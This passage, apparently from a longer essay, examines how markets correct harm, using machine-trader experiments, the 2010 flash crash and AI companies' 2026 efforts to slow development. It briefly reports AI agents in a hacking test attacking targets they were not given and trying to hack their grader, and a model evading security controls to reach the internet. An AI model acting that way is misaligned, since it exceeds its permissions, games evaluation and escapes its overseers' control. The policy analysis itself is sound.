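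One worry about such a system is that a single powerful agent might take it over. Qi and colleagues added an agent that could use every tool in the finance test, while the others had one tool each. The generalist briefly multiplied, then fell back to a single copy as the specialists did better at their own parts of the work. This is mildly encouraging for those who hope that many limited AI systems could compete with a general one. But the agents shared one underlying model, and none could gain by breaking the rules.

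### Where the wants come from

The agents in *Economy of Minds* use money only to stay in the auction. They work on chips and company finances only because Qi and colleagues chose those tasks and paid for the answers. If the researchers had paid for convincing lies, the same auctions and bankruptcies would have selected agents that lied well.

Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, proposes another system of this kind. A planner defines a measure of what the whole system should achieve, and each agent receives a price that reflects how much its action improves that measure. If an action would improve the measure by 8, an agent that can perform it at a cost of 5 will do so, and an agent whose cost is 9 will not. The planner never needs to know either cost, so the system uses dispersed knowledge much as Hayek described. Grassi proves that, under certain mathematical conditions, agents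 that follow their own interests reach the outcome that is best by the planner's measure. Grassi also says that whether the measure reflects human values is outside the paper's scope.

Someone has to choose a goal for machine traders, because they need some reason to demand one good over another. *The Free-Market Algorithm* (Jaraiz, 2026) describes simulated traders that combine goods into new ones, open firms to produce them, and close the firms that can't sell. Starting from single atoms, the program took less than five minutes to find all 12 amino acids that were feasible in its simulated chemistry. Jaraiz says that nobody prescribes an objective and that the market itself determines what succeeds, but his code makes the traders prefer the most complex goods available.

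A person who buys a pencil has her own reason for wanting it, which no one had to program. A machine can bid for her, and if the market has good rules, it may not even have to bid well, as long as it tries to get what she wants. An economy of traders like Jaraiz's could have plenty of trade and invention, and score close to 100 percent on Gode and Sunder's measure, while producing increasingly complicated things that no person had asked for.

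## What corrects a market when it does harm

How long a market goes on harming people depends on its **corrective feedback**, which is any process by which the harm a system does changes what it does next. An economy of machine traders that made things no person had asked for would still correct many of its own mistakes. A firm that overpaid for parts would lose money, and one that found no buyers would close. But if most buyers were machines, these losses would push production toward whatever the machines were trying to get.

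### Six channels

Suppose a pencil factory switches to a cheaper lacquer. The lacquer gives some customers a rash, makes the workers cough, and kills fish that a village downstream lives on. At least six things could make the factory stop using it.

| Channel | How it could stop the factory | What it needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and bankruptcy | The lacquer loses the factory money, so the factory drops it or closes | Enough money to affect the factory's profits |
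| Buyers leaving | Customers switch to another brand | Noticing the rash, and having money to spend elsewhere |
| Workers refusing | Workers quit, strike or warn the public | Noticing the cough, and doing work that the factory needs |
| Lawsuits | A court orders the factory to pay or to stop | Evidence of the harm, and standing (the legal right to bring a case) |
| Regulation | An agency fines the factory or bans the lacquer | Officials who learn of the harm and have the power to act |
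| Elections | Voters replace officials who ignored the harm | A vote, and enough other voters who agree |

The villagers buy few pencils and don't work at the factory, so they have to rely on courts, regulators and elections. If they live across a border, they can't vote against the officials who allow the dumping and may not be able to sue. Someone also has to notice the harm and trace it to the lacquer, which would be hard if the fish died off over twenty years.

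Losses and bankruptcy remove unprofitable activity, whether or not it is harmful. On the river with ten firms, losses closed the four that still treated their waste. This feedback keeps a market efficient, because firms that waste resources lose them to firms that use them better. But it keeps a market serving people only if harming them is expensive, and the other channels of correction mostly work by making it so.

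Goldstein and Salib count on tort liability, the duty to pay for harm done to others, to deal with externalities. Suppose each of the ten firms saves 5 by dumping and does 8 worth of damage to the town downstream. If courts make the firms pay for all the damage, each loses 3 by dumping and has good reason to stop. If the townspeople can prove only half the damage, each firm pays 4, still gains 1, and keeps dumping. Liability deters dumping only if the firms expect to pay for more than five eighths of the damage.

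### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

All six channels can take weeks or years, which is too slow when machines can do damage in seconds. The flash crash is the best-documented case of people correcting a market that was moving faster than they could follow. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it together. Their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, describes how the main share indexes, already down more than 4 percent, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

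Fears about European government debt had made investors nervous that day. Many had withdrawn their offers to buy the E-Mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A mutual fund company then began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, handled partly by people, had taken the company more than five hours.

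| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7 percent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software halts E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

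The program offered more contracts when trading was heavy, as though heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program offers 900 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, could raise the volume to 30,000 by passing the same contracts back and forth. The program would then offer 2,700, and the price would fall because nobody new wanted to own them. Something like this happened shortly before the halt, when high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

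The five-second halt was long enough for some of the selling pressure to ease and for more buyers to appear. It didn't stop the seller, whose program kept selling for more than five minutes while prices rose.

Individual shares took longer to recover, partly because many trading firms had set their own systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data was wrong or something terrible had happened. This was sensible for each firm, but so many stopped trading that some shares had almost no buyers. A few shares sold for a penny, while others sold for as much as $100,000. The exchange's pause had helped because it applied to everyone at once, whereas the firms paused separately and left fewer people to trade with. That evening, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from where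 they had been at 2:40.

Five weeks later, the SEC approved a rule that halts trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moves 10 percent within five minutes. In September it extended the rule to about a thousand companies and some funds, and approved clearer standards for canceling trades. Regulators also considered blocking trades outside a set price range. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news caused the next fall.

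The first correction worked without anyone having to notice the crash, because people at the exchange had already chosen the conditions for a halt. They had several advantages that regulators often lack. A falling price is easy to measure, all E-Mini trading ran through one exchange, and the exchanges could undo the worst trades. The correction also addressed only efficiency. It restored orderly prices regardless of what harm a company did, so the shares of one that poisoned a river would have recovered too.

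### The race among AI developers in 2026

AI companies have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can halt them all at once, and a company that stops alone risks losing ground to the others. In 2026 several of them tried to slow down together, which directly tested whether competitors can escape this kind of trap.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version that took effect in February dropped this pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

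In July, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter about "pacing the frontier", which means advancing AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up. During a test of their hacking skills that month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets they had not been given and tried to hack the system grading them. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a yellow flag in a Formula 1 race, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He acknowledged that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

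Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed one in September. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors do.
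2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a slowdown had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that with current models, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

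Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani and Chan pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that putting this into practice would be harder. Later that month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

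### The government's response

President Trump first dismissed the idea of new rules, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But on September 29, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. The administration also set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents.

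The accord had no deadlines for these controls until officials met the companies on December 3. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and to aim for a review by an independent committee of each board by the same date. A company that misses a date may be embarrassed, but the accord provides no fine.

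States have gone further by passing laws. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they manage the most serious risks, and New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the most capable models, takes effect in January 2027. These laws do less than the companies now say they want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called on November 30 for federal legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants authorities to be able to block the training or use of a model that is too dangerous. Companies would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and they would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they had followed the rules.

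Liability is a weaker deterrent when a company could do more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a company worth 100 takes a 1 percent risk of doing 10,000 worth of damage. The expected damage to other people is 100, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only 1. The threat of a lawsuit may discourage ordinary carelessness, but for a disaster larger than the company, someone has to intervene before it happens.

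Government may be too slow for this. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The SEC took five weeks, which was quick for a regulator, but it already had authority over the exchanges and a simple measure of what had gone wrong.

### How much the companies slowed

Anthropic also announced on November 30 that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment first, and said it would wait longer if the improvements weren't good enough. Smaller research projects continued. As an experiment, whenever a new model advanced the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it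 for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that hours after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

The 14-day wait is short compared with the one Amodei wants from Congress, perhaps because a company could accept a short wait alone but would have good reason to refuse a long one unless its rivals had to wait too. Suppose two companies each need 120 days to build a new generation of models, and only one waits. After three generations, that company is 42 days behind if the wait adds 14 days to each generation, and 225 days behind, or almost two generations, if it adds 75.

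This supports the alarmed reading, and so does Anthropic's February decision. Amodei himself says commercial pressure toward a race to the bottom is real and argues that only a law can make all companies comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches' more scornful blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when pretraining would have begun, and that the company decides when its own safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including one ten days after the September essay.

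But both companies did hold back. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of restraint, because they followed its own failures and carrying on could have led to more. Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. The delay was partly meant to protect the model from theft, which serves Anthropic's interests but could also protect other people from harm. Anthropic had already told investors in October, before it sold shares to the public, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. Outsiders couldn't check this claim, but they had a reason to believe it, because a false statement to investors could have legal consequences. Even Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that something was delayed.

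Amodei also describes a way competition can encourage caution. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", though he admits it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The example is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce, but the evidence for it is his own account.

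Critics think the slowdown is far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most capable AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

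By early December, the companies had delayed some work by weeks, mostly acting separately. Ten firms that considered only their own finances would not have done even that, so the strongest claims about competitive traps seem wrong. But the companies still have no joint limit that any of them could enforce, and an agreement among American companies would leave out their rivals in China.

A legally required waiting period for AI models would resemble a stock exchange's trading pause, because it would bind every American competitor at once. But officials would have to argue about whether a model was "much more capable" than the last one, whereas they can measure a 10 percent fall in a share price exactly. And if a model did serious damage, nobody could undo it the way an exchange can cancel trades.

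A waiting period would also have to comply with other laws. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Governments made that law to protect customers from high prices, so a rule that corrects one harm can make another harder to correct.

### If machines become the workers, buyers and owners

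Losses and bankruptcy would still push firms to serve whoever had money to spend. Customers' decisions to leave would matter less to firms as those customers' share of spending fell, and that share depends on who owns the machines as well as on wages.

Of the checks on a market, AI would most directly weaken workers' power to refuse harmful work, and AI companies may be among the first places this happens. Amodei's recruits have influence because the companies compete to hire them, but he also says that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has been driving progress since the summer of 2026. A company whose models did most of its research would care less why a candidate had turned it down. Developers could train AI systems to refuse harmful work, but then the developers would decide what counted as harmful.

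Lawsuits, regulation and elections won't necessarily weaken in the same way, because people don't have to earn wages to sue or vote. A villager with no job could still sue the pencil factory if she could afford a lawyer or find a free one, and AI might make legal help much cheaper. She would also need a defendant with assets a court could reach, and an AI-run firm with no owner might move its money abroad.

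Regulators would have to understand what the machines were doing. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely supervise AI labor, because there may be too much of it and it may be too fast and complicated. The flash crash suggests a partial answer, since people can set a limit in advance and let machines enforce it. This works for harms that someone has thought of and knows how to measure, but it would have done little for the fish if nobody had known that the lacquer was poisonous.

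The legal channels could also weaken indirectly. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies could use the money they earn from AI to influence policy and public opinion, and that the resulting policies could increase those earnings. People could still vote, but they might hear mostly from the companies they were supposed to restrain. A democracy could still break up such companies, as the United States did with Standard Oil, but only while its government depended more on voters than on the companies.
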